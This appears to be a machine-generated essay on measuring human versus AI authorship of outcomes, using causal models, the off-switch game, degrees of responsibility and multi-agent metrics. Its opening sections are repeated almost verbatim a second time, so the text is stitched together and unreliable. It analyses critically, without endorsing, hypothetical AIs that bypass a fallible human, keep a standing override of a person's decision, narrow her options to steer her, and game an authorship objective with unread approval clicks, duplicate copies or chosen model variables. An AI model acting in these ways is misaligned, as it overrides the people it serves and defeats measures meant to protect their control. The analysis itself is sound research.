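# Measuring whether an outcome was authored by a person or by an AI

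## What a measure of authorship would have to do

When a person and an AI both contribute to a result, it can be hard to say whose result it is. Authorship is the relation between an agent and an outcome that makes the outcome that agent's doing. An authorship measure is a rule that takes a description of who did what and returns a number for how far the person, or the AI, authored the outcome. The outcome may be a text, a diagnosis or a change in somebody's life. Formally, it is the value that a variable ends up with.

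*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) points out that instructors, publishers and copyright offices already want a measure of authorship for writing. A more demanding use is to put the measure into an AI's objective, the quantity that its developers build or train it to maximize. Theories of causation, information theory and formal models of power all supply candidate measures, though most were developed for other purposes.

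### Why an AI that knows better might still defer

The standard formal account of deference to people does not use the concept of authorship. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot has a possible action worth some amount U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or stop it. Its incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options.

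Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the incentive to wait is 4. If the robot is instead certain that U = 10, acting and waiting for the perfect judge are both worth 10, so the incentive is zero. If she wrongly stops the action one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better by bypassing her.

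Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to defer to a person comes from its uncertainty about what she prefers and its assumption that she is good at acting on her preferences. This incentive has limits, and in their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise argues that a robot has less reason to hand over control when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

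That is the right answer for the toddler, but it is a worse one for an adult choosing where to live, because it protects her less as the AI gets better at predicting her. She needs a separate reason that holds even when the AI is right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a version of it in *The Problem of Authority*. He argues that a person may justifiably submit to another's will only if she would act on better reasons by doing so and the matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. Where to live, whom to marry and what work to do are plausible cases where the authority would choose better but still should not decide.

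Some developers already ask for something like this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, list "People's autonomy and right to self-determination" among the values to weigh. They want the model to respect a choice within a person's own purview even where it may harm the chooser. Their document leaves the weighing to judgment. A written objective can't do that. It would have to look something like

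value to the person + λ × her authorship,

where λ is the weight. In the example above, waiting cost one unit of value. If waiting gives her an authorship of 1 and going around her gives 0, the AI waits whenever λ is above 1. If nobody can say what the second term is, λ multiplies nothing.

### Six versions of one move

Comparing measures of authorship requires cases precise enough to compute with. The usual tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill (1 if there is, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat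 comes out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = 1", leaving the other equations alone and solving again. The meat then comes out rare. This calculation gives a precise meaning to "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare", which is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

Suppose Mara has an AI assistant and may or may not move to another town. Let W be what she wants, D what she tells the assistant she has decided, and M what happens. Each is 1 for moving and 0 for staying. In every version below, she moves (M = 1).

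- ORDER. Mara decides to move and the AI carries it out, down to the van and the forms. M = D.
- APPROVAL CLICK. The AI plans everything and Mara approves the plan unread. If A is the plan (1 for a plan to move) and C her click, then M = A × C, and C is 1 whatever A contains.
- STANDING OVERRIDE. Mara decides to move and the AI carries it out. Had she decided to stay, the AI would have reversed her decision and moved her anyway. M = 1 for either value of D.
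- MIND READING. The AI has an accurate picture of what Mara wants and acts on it whatever she says. M = W, and D has dropped out.
- WHIM. The AI makes the move hang on which shoe Mara puts on first that morning. M = S, where S is 1 for the left shoe. She has no idea of the rule and doesn't care about the shoe.
- SHORTLIST. Sixty-four towns would suit Mara. The AI shows her two and she picks one, so here the outcome is a town and no longer a yes or no.

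Nobody appears to have surveyed people on these exact cases, so calling a verdict "widely shared" rests on argument and on similar cases. Three of the verdicts still seem fairly safe to describe that way.

In ORDER the move is Mara's, even though the AI does nearly all the work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, similarly observes that a system can produce most of a text while only executing a plan the person had already formed, and that a person can write every sentence while the system shapes the central angle. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on detecting AI text whose author drafted it with AI help, also treats contribution and authorship as different roles. However, *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites work by Formosa and colleagues in which people credited a human creator with less authorship as outside help increased, and the effect did not depend entirely on whether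 the helper was a person or a machine. That finding concerns creative work, where execution matters a great deal, so I would not expect it to apply fully to hiring a van, but a measure that scored ORDER a little below the maximum could still be reasonable.

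## What a measure of authorship would have to do

When a person and an AI system both contribute to a result, it can be hard to say whose result it is. Authorship is the relation between an agent and an outcome that makes the outcome the agent's doing. An authorship measure is a rule that takes a description of who did what and returns a number for how far the person, or the AI, authored the outcome. The outcome may be a text, a diagnosis or a change in somebody's life. Formally, it is the value a variable ends up with.

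*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) points out that instructors, publishers and copyright offices already want numerical measures of authorship for writing. A more demanding use is to put such a measure into an AI's objective, the quantity its developers build or train it to maximize. Theories of causation, information theory and formal models of power all supply candidate measures, though most were developed for other purposes.

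### Why an AI that knows better might still defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an influential formal account of deference to people that does not use the concept of authorship. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Its incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two options.

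Suppose the robot assigns 60% probability to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the incentive to wait is 4. If the robot is instead certain that U = 10, waiting for a perfect judge is worth the same as acting, so the incentive is zero. If she wrongly stops the action one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot does better by acting without waiting for her.

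Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to defer to a person comes from its uncertainty about what she prefers, together with its assumption that she is good at acting on her preferences. As an example of where deference should stop, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise states that a robot has less incentive to hand over control if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

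That is the right answer for the toddler. It is a worse one for an adult choosing where to live, because it protects her less as the AI gets better at predicting her. Protecting her choice would take a separate reason that holds even when the AI is right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a version of such a reason in *The Problem of Authority*. He argues that one person may justifiably submit to another's will only if doing so would lead them to act on better reasons and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. Where to live, whom to marry and what work to do are plausibly matters where an adviser would choose better but still should not make the choice.

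At least one developer already asks for something like this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, list "People's autonomy and right to self-determination" among the values to weigh. They want the model to respect a choice within a person's own purview even where it may harm the chooser. Their document leaves the weighing to judgment. A written objective can't do that. It would have to look something like

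value to the person + λ × her authorship,

where λ is the weight. In the example above, waiting for the fallible judge cost one unit of value. If waiting gives her an authorship of 1 and going around her gives 0, the AI waits whenever λ is above 1. If nobody can say what the second term is, λ multiplies nothing.

### Six versions of one move

Comparing measures requires cases precise enough to compute with, and the usual tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill (1 if there is, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3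 and the meat comes out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = 1" and solving again with the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare. This calculation gives a precise meaning to the counterfactual "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare". A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different.

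Suppose Mara has an AI assistant and may move to another town. Let W be what she wants, D what she tells the assistant she has decided, and M what happens, with 1 for moving and 0 for staying. In every version below, she ends up in a new town.

- ORDER. Mara decides to move and the AI carries it out, down to the van and the forms. M = D.
- APPROVAL CLICK. The AI plans everything and Mara approves the plan unread. If A is the plan (1 for a plan to move) and C her click, then M = A × C, and C is 1 whatever A contains.
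- STANDING OVERRIDE. Mara decides to move and the AI carries it out. Had she decided to stay, the AI would have reversed her decision and moved her anyway. M = 1 for either value of D.
- MIND READING. The AI has an accurate picture of what Mara wants and acts on it whatever she says. M = W, and D has dropped out.
- WHIM. The AI makes the move hang on which shoe Mara puts on first that morning. M = S, where S is 1 for the left shoe. She has no idea of the rule and doesn't care about the shoe.
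- SHORTLIST. Sixty-four towns would suit Mara. The AI shows her two and she picks one, so here the outcome is a town and no longer a yes or no.

Nobody appears to have surveyed people about these exact cases, so the claim that a verdict is "widely shared" rests on argument and on similar cases. The claim still seems fairly safe for ORDER, APPROVAL CLICK and WHIM.

In ORDER the move is Mara's, even though the AI does nearly all the work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, makes the same observation about writing. A system can produce most of a text while executing a plan the person had already formed, and a person can write every sentence while the system shapes the central angle. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text that came out of exchanges with a chatbot, also treats contribution and authorship as different roles. However, *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026)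 cites work by Formosa and colleagues in which people credited a human creator with less authorship as outside help increased, and the effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. That finding may not carry over to hiring a van, because it concerns creative work, where the execution is much of the point. Still, a measure could defensibly put ORDER a little below the maximum.

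APPROVAL CLICK belongs mostly to the AI. The closest real case is the peer reviewer Ye describes, who submits model-generated objections without being able to evaluate or defend them. The reviewer remains formally responsible, and perhaps Mara does too, but someone can be responsible for a decision without having made it. In WHIM, Mara's behaviour completely determines the outcome, yet the move is still not her doing in any sense worth protecting, largely because she doesn't know the rule. If she did, she could use the shoe as a switch, and WHIM would become ORDER with a strange interface.

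The other three divide people for reasons that philosophers of autonomy have debated for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates freedom, the ability to act and make one's desires effective, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are one's own. In STANDING OVERRIDE, Mara acts on her own desire and it comes true, but she was never able to stay. Someone who cares that she acted on her own desire and fulfilled it will call her the author, while someone who cares that she could not have stayed will hesitate.

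In MIND READING, Mara's desire takes effect without her decision playing any part. The case also raises the question of which desires are hers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that the desires that count are the ones a person identifies with and wants to act on. On this view, if Mara longs to leave but has resolved to stay near her sick father, an AI that acts on the longing overrules her, even if it has read the longing accurately. Critics reply that her resolve may be no more authentic than her longing, since guilt or pressure can produce a resolve as easily as a longing.

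Some writers hold that a person is not autonomous if others have narrowed her options, however freely she picks among the rest. The standard objection is that people freely choose such limits all the time, and a theory that discounts those choices relies on an unstated view about how to live. In SHORTLIST, the list looks like a service if Mara asked for two towns because sixty-four were too many, but if the AI chose the pair to steer her, the decision looks like the AI's, with a small part left to her.

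Asking Mara how much the move felt like hers would not settle any of this. In STANDING OVERRIDE, for example, she would feel entirely in charge. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, review evidence that people's sense of control can differ from their actual control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) measures felt agency in creative work but treats it as an unreliable guide to who contributed what.

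### Looking back and looking ahead

Part of the disagreement goes away once we separate two questions: who authored what has already happened, and how much people are in a position to author from now on.

Causal models can help with both. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that a model's equations give the results of every intervention it can represent, whatever in fact took place, while claims about what caused what depend on what actually happened. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her. The simple test "would it have happened anyway?" therefore clears Suzy, but almost everyone says she broke the bottle. STANDING OVERRIDE is much like this example, with Mara as Suzy and the AI as a Billy who throws only if Suzy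 doesn't. Looking back, there is a good case that Mara caused the outcome, even though on the morning of her decision it was the only one she could bring about.

APPROVAL CLICK can show the opposite pattern. If Mara could have read the plan and refused it, she still had the ability to direct her life but didn't use it. Mitelut and colleagues define agency only in this forward-looking sense, as the ability to select among several valuable goals and achieve the ones selected. An AI's objective has to rank actions before their results are known, so a forward-looking measure fits it more naturally. A backward-looking measure can also serve, but only if the AI predicts how much credit Mara will deserve once the move is over.

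### Four tests

A measure of authorship should pass four tests to be used as an objective. It should give the right answer in clear cases. An AI should be able to compute it from a world model (the AI's internal model of how states of the world follow from actions). Its free settings should not determine the answer. Finally, the measure should still give the right answer when something maximises it.

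It is hard to check whether a measure fits the clear cases, because in ordinary examples everything that might matter varies together. Amin and colleagues examined a score, developed by Xie and colleagues, that estimates a person's contribution to a text from how well her prompt predicts it. The score fell in the expected order as people supplied less, from a full draft to a summary to a title to a bare subject, and it agreed with 96% of human pairwise judgments. But a fuller draft contains both more contribution and more copyable information, so these results can't show which of the two the score tracked. Only cases that change one while holding the other fixed can show that. WHIM serves this purpose by keeping the outcome's dependence on Mara while removing her reasons.

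Whether a measure can be computed depends partly on what the model contains. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a forward-looking measure of how many goals people can attain. It requires a model of how the world responds to actions and how people would behave if they had a given goal, but not knowledge of anyone's actual goals. A measure that compares the result with what Mara really wanted also needs W, which is much harder to obtain. Some facts are also missing from the record. Amin and colleagues consider a prompt that the user might have written or might have pasted from an earlier model's output. If the user's true share of the work is 0.8 when she wrote the prompt and 0 when she pasted it, any single number computed from the transcript is off by at least 0.4 in at least one case. APPROVAL CLICK raises the same problem for an AI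 whose model records clicks but not reading.

Free settings are the choices a measure leaves to whoever applies it. For causal measures, the main one is which variables to include. In APPROVAL CLICK, a modeller who includes the click finds that there would have been no move without it, so Mara is a cause. Another modeller notes that she approves everything, treats her approval as a background condition, like the oxygen around the grill, and leaves her out of the model. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) finds the leading definition of causation resilient overall but still very sensitive to that choice. Halpern and Pearl, who devised the definition, call this "a feature of our model, not a bug" in *Causes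 and Explanations*, because it shifts the argument to which model is better. That is a fair reply in court, where opposing counsel can attack the model. But when the measure is part of an AI's objective, the AI controls the model, and there may be nobody to challenge it.

Numerical settings can matter as much. Leaving aside a discount for delay, Heitzig and Potham take the probability that a person attains each goal if she pursues it, raise each probability to a power ζ greater than 1, add the results and take the logarithm to base 2. A person who can reach two goals for certain scores 1 bit at every ζ. A person with even odds of reaching any of five goals scores about 1.2 bits at ζ = 1.1 but about 0.3 at ζ = 2, so she ranks higher at the first setting and lower at the second. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that ζ exceed 1. They argue that 2 is a natural choice, and they acknowledge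 making pragmatic choices elsewhere.

The last test is whether a measure can be gamed, meaning that someone can score high on it without bringing about what it was meant to track. Amin and colleagues found that adding a trivial instruction to a request that gave only a title, one that contributed nothing to the article's substance, raised its writing score above that of a request that supplied the article's key ideas. For the same articles from one model, the average score was 85% human when the evaluator saw the whole prompt and 15% when it saw only the user's visible request.

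An AI that maximises a measure will look for such gaps, so a measure can describe past cases well and still fail when used this way. Two of Mara's cases illustrate this. If an AI is rewarded for making outcomes depend on what she does, WHIM scores as well as ORDER without the AI changing its own plans. If it is rewarded when she made the decision that preceded the outcome, it can keep a STANDING OVERRIDE in reserve in case she decides against its plan. It might also influence her wishes until they match what it already planned to do.

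## Causal responsibility and its degrees

Lawyers commonly test whether an event caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. If not, the event is a but-for cause. In ORDER, changing Mara's decision D from 1 to 0 changes the outcome M from 1 to 0, so her decision is a but-for cause of the move.

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a dry forest in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither counts as a cause under the test. This problem is known as overdetermination. The test also fails when a cause has a backup. Billy's throw is the backup for Suzy's, and Mara's decision also has one in STANDING OVERRIDE.

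### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repair the but-for test by applying it under a contingency, meaning an imagined change to some other part of the story. Suzy's throw can count as a cause because it would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. On its own, this test would also count Billy's throw, which would have been decisive if Suzy had not thrown, even though his rock never touched the bottle. The definition therefore has to limit which contingencies count.

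Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the original 2001 definition, under which an event X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. One can divide the model's variables into a group Z, containing X and whatever carries its effect to the outcome, and a group W containing the rest, and then find a setting of W for which two things are true. (a) Changing X removes the outcome. (b) Leaving X alone keeps the outcome, even after putting any selection of the variables in Z back to the values they really had.
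3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause of the bottle's breaking, because throwing the rock is enough.

Condition 2(b) rules Billy out as a cause only if the model has variables for whose rock hit. Suppose Suzy's rock hits whenever she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. If Suzy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if Billy throws, so 2(a) holds. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, and resetting "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole even though he throws, so 2(b) fails. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, nothing distinguishes the two children, and both count as causes.

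*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) retells the example that led Halpern and Pearl to revise their definition of causation in 2005. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't fire it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. The updated definition requires condition 2(b) to hold for every part of this imagined change as well as the whole. If only C's action is changed, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

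Halpern's 2015 revision is simpler. It lets us hold some of the other variables at their actual values, but not set them to different ones. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0 and remove her throw, the bottle survives. In the burning forest, neither the match nor the lightning is a cause any longer, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

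### From causes to degrees

All three versions give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern turn that into a number. If X = x is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values one must change to make X decisive.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch before a given voter becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, each voter has degree 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that these degrees match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

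The degrees of the six winning voters in a 6–5 vote add up to 6, while those of the eleven voters in an 11–0 vote add up to a little under 2. The degree measures how close each act came to being decisive, not each participant's share of the outcome, so we can't infer the AI's degree from Mara's degree of 1.

### Mara's degrees

Scoring both Mara and the AI requires at least one variable in each case for what the AI does. In ORDER, let E represent the AI carrying out the move, so that E = D and M = E. APPROVAL CLICK already has the AI's plan A and Mara's click C. STANDING OVERRIDE allows several reasonable models. In the models below, P is 1 if the AI has an override in place, and R is 1 if the override fires. These models leave out the AI's work with the van and the forms, which would score 1 as it does in ORDER. The degrees follow Chockler and Halpern's definition.

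| Case | Equations | Mara | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER | E = D, M = E | 1 | 1 |
| APPROVAL CLICK | M = A × C | 1 | 1 |
| STANDING OVERRIDE, her decision only | M = 1 | 0 | no variable |
| STANDING OVERRIDE, with the policy | M = max(D, P) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| STANDING OVERRIDE, with policy and firing | R = P × (1 − D), M = max(D, R) | 1 | 0 |

This measure gives ORDER and APPROVAL CLICK the same result. In APPROVAL CLICK, Mara's click, which she made without reading, scores 1 because the move would not have happened without it. The AI's plan scores 1 for the same reason. The measure fails the most basic test of an authorship measure because it can't distinguish ORDER, the clearest case of a move that is Mara's, from APPROVAL CLICK, where the move is mostly the AI's doing.

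The degree also does not measure how much an act could have changed. In SHORTLIST, Mara's pick scores 1 because she would have lived elsewhere if she had picked the other town. The AI's list also scores 1, because a different pair would have led her to a different town. Neither score reflects that she chose between two towns while the AI chose among sixty-four. In WHIM, the shoe scores 1. In MIND READING, her wish scores 1 and her decision scores 0, so the scores at least show what the AI is acting on.

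In STANDING OVERRIDE, Mara's degree of responsibility can be 0, 1/2 or 1 for the same story, depending on which variables the model includes. If the model contains only her decision and the move, nothing can make her decision decisive, so she gets 0. If it also contains the override policy, her decision becomes decisive after one change, removing the policy, so she gets 1/2. By symmetry the policy also gets 1/2, although it never did anything. Adding a variable R for whether the override fired raises Mara's responsibility to 1. The override did not fire, so R can be held at its actual value of 0, and her decision is then decisive without any changes. The policy drops to 0 for the same reason that Billy did. This last result fits Harry Frankfurt's argument that an unused override need not make an act any less a person's own.

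The result also depends on which version of the definition is used. In the middle model, Mara's decision and the override are each a cause under the original and updated definitions. Under Halpern's revision, neither is a cause on its own, but the pair is. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee and an assassin, after a change of heart, never adds the poison. Most people deny that the antidote caused the man to survive, and Halpern counts it in the revision's favour that it gives the same result. He also thinks it reasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

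The result also depends on how k is counted. Chockler and Halpern count only variables that take a new value. Chockler's 2016 restatement counts every variable in the contingency, including those held at their real values, which lowers Mara's degree in the last model from 1 to 1/2. Excluding contingencies that could not happen, such as an override that is in place but fails to fire when she decides to stay, also lowers it to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern consider such a rule for Suzy, whose degree also falls from 1 to 1/2.

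### Several agents acting over time

A single equation for the move is a poor description of an AI that takes many actions over months alongside other people and systems. Researchers on multi-agent systems have built versions of causal responsibility for that setting. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define three relations between an agent and an outcome:

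- Active responsibility: given what the agent does, the others cannot prevent the outcome.
- Passive responsibility: given what the others do, the agent could have prevented it.
- Contributive responsibility: the agent belongs to some group whose actions guarantee the outcome, and the rest of that group's actions would not have.

If three people push a heavy car that two could move, nobody is actively responsible, because no one could have moved it alone. Nobody is passively responsible either, because if any one of them had not pushed, the other two would still have moved it. All three are contributively responsible. No agent bears any kind of responsibility for an outcome that would happen under every possible plan.

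In APPROVAL CLICK, Mara and the AI are both passively responsible, and neither is actively responsible. The same is true in ORDER if the AI could have refused. In STANDING OVERRIDE, responsibility depends on whether we hold fixed the AI's actions or its policy. If we hold fixed only that the AI did not intervene, Mara could have stayed, so she is passively responsible. If we hold fixed its policy of intervening if she decides to stay, she could not have stayed, and the AI is actively responsible.

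*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) holds policies fixed and produces numbers that can be used as shares of responsibility. For each group of agents, it calculates the probability of the outcome if that group follows its actual strategy and all other agents do their best to prevent the outcome. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, the average amount by which it raises that probability when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join.

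They illustrate this with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. A crash is certain if neither brakes. Its probability is 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's degree is therefore

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

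and the second car's is 0.24. The first gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. Together they make 0.88, which is the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

In APPROVAL CLICK, this method gives Mara and the AI 1/2 each, since neither could have guaranteed the move without the other. It also gives them 1/2 each in ORDER if the AI was free to refuse. The degrees are now shares, but the unread click still counts as much as the real decision. In STANDING OVERRIDE, an AI that could have refused to move her gets 1 and Mara gets 0, the reverse of the result from the most detailed model above.

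Mu and Najib designed the measure for outcomes that people want to avoid. For desirable outcomes, they suggest assuming that everybody outside the group tries to bring the outcome about. Taken literally, this leaves no credit to distribute when a good outcome was certain, because nobody could have made it more likely. A measure of authorship has to cover good outcomes too, so the formula would need more than this change of assumption.

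*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) measures each of Parker and colleagues' three relations in three ways. One metric counts possible histories, the second adds up their probabilities, and the third uses entropy, which here means how fast the number of suitable histories grows with their length. Mu and Oren added entropy because probabilities can stop being informative over long periods. A condition that must hold at every step and one that must hold only once in every hundred steps both have probabilities that shrink to zero, although the first is far harder to satisfy. In their example, the entropy is 1 bit for the first condition and about 1.99 bits for the second, out of a possible 2.

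The metrics can give very different results for the same case. *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) works through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with probability 3/4. The outcome being assessed is that, by some deadline, a round ends with either both players cooperating or only the second cooperating. In the plan considered, only the second cooperates in the final round. The counting metric gives the first player an active responsibility of 1/2, because its defection accounts for one of the two possible endings. The probability metric gives 1/4, because that ending is less likely than mutual cooperation. Under the entropy metric, the degree rises towards 1 as the game gets longer and is already about 0.9 at ten rounds.

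None of the three numbers is easy to defend. The outcome is equivalent to the second player cooperating at least once, which the first player cannot control. Under the yes-or-no definition, the first player is not actively responsible.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure how much one agent limits what another can do. Each agent on a grid can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which makes seventeen possible actions. To score agent i's effect on agent j, they count the actions j would have had if i had made a baseline move, subtract the actions j actually has, and divide by the baseline count. If j would have had ten actions and has eight, the score is 0.2.

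This score also misses overdetermination when applied to individuals. If two agents block the same two squares, removing either one changes nothing, and each scores 0. George and colleagues therefore also score groups by replacing all members' actions at once. In a scene where a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians, the individual scores show that it restricts three of them. The group scores show that it also restricts the other four, but only in combination with another pedestrian.

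Applied by analogy to SHORTLIST, the score captures what the degree of responsibility missed. If the baseline is showing Mara all sixty-four towns, an AI that shows her two has removed 62/64 of her options, or 97%. If the baseline is showing her ten towns, the figure is 80%, and if it is showing her some other pair, the figure is 0. George and colleagues use staying still as the baseline for every agent, which is reasonable for a robot among pedestrians, but there is no equally obvious baseline for an assistant whose job is to recommend towns.

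### What the calculation costs

Mara's cases have a handful of variables, so anyone can work them out by hand. For larger models, a program may have to search through an enormous number of contingencies. Under the original definition, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. When variables can take more values, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that the problem is harder again in general under the updated definition. Under Halpern's revision, it is again NP-complete for a single-variable cause.

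Computing the degree means answering several such questions in a row to find the smallest k. For agents acting over time, Mu and Najib, and also Mu and Oren, show that their calculations need only a manageable amount of memory, but this doesn't guarantee that the calculations are fast. Checking contributive responsibility can mean checking every possible group, and twenty agents form about a million groups. Some related questions are easier. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, give a logic for group responsibility with an efficient checking procedure.

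Engineers have used these ideas to check hardware designs for years, so their experience is a good guide to how the theory works in practice. Chockler reports that the full calculation of responsibility is intractable for all but very small systems. It becomes manageable if one looks only for causes whose degree of responsibility is at or above some threshold. If a model has a hundred independent two-valued variables and the threshold is 1/3, then k is at most 2, which leaves about 5,000 combinations of changes to try for each candidate cause, compared with more than 10²⁹ without the threshold. A tool in IBM's verification platform instead computes an approximate set of causes in a single pass. Chockler says the result is exact on all but contrived examples.

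An AI whose objective included a degree of responsibility would have to repeat this calculation for every plan it considered, so it would need approximations like these and a small causal model. Contrived examples would be a larger problem for it than for a hardware engineer, because optimising the objective could favour plans that create them.

### Three ways to raise the score

The easiest way for an AI to game this measure is to add a formal human step. Suppose the AI's objective is value to Mara plus λ times her degree of responsibility. It can plan everything itself, put a confirmation button at the end and get the full λ, because her click is a but-for cause of the outcome. This holds even if she always clicks, because the definition depends on what would happen if she didn't (C = 0), not on how likely that is.

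One possible defence is to consider what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that structural equations alone cannot settle causation, and adds a theory of defaults. A later version, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, excludes contingencies that are less normal than the actual situation. If Mara approves everything, refusing a plan would be abnormal, so her click no longer counts as a cause. But the same rule also denies predictable people credit for their choices. If everyone who knows Mara expected her to move, deciding to stay would be abnormal, so she loses the credit for ORDER. One could instead define "normal" as what a careful person would do. Refusing a bad plan would then be normal, and her click to approve it unread would count as a cause again.

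If the objective penalises the AI's own degree of responsibility, the AI can lower it by adding contributors. A single planner whose plan goes ahead has degree 1. Eleven copies that vote unanimously for the same plan have degree 1/6 each, and 1,001 copies have 1/501 each. Chockler and Halpern point out that a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree of responsibility for the outcome, so ordinary good engineering lowers the score even if the AI doesn't intend it.

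Shares can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose nine copies of the AI each submit the same plan, any one of them is enough, and Mara's click is still necessary. By Mu and Najib's method, her share rises from 1/2 to 9/10, even though she still hasn't read the plan, because she completes the set in every order of joining except those in which she comes first. Treating all the copies as one agent would restore the original figure, but the measure would then need a rule for which systems count as one agent. This is easy for identical copies but much harder for an AI that hires outside contractors or uses another company's model.

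The remaining trick is to choose the variables, or the values they can take. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that a model without a variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's cancer. Likewise, a model without a variable for the override cannot assign the override any responsibility. To make Mara score 1 in STANDING OVERRIDE, an AI would include a variable for whether the override fired, which is a reasonable variable to include.

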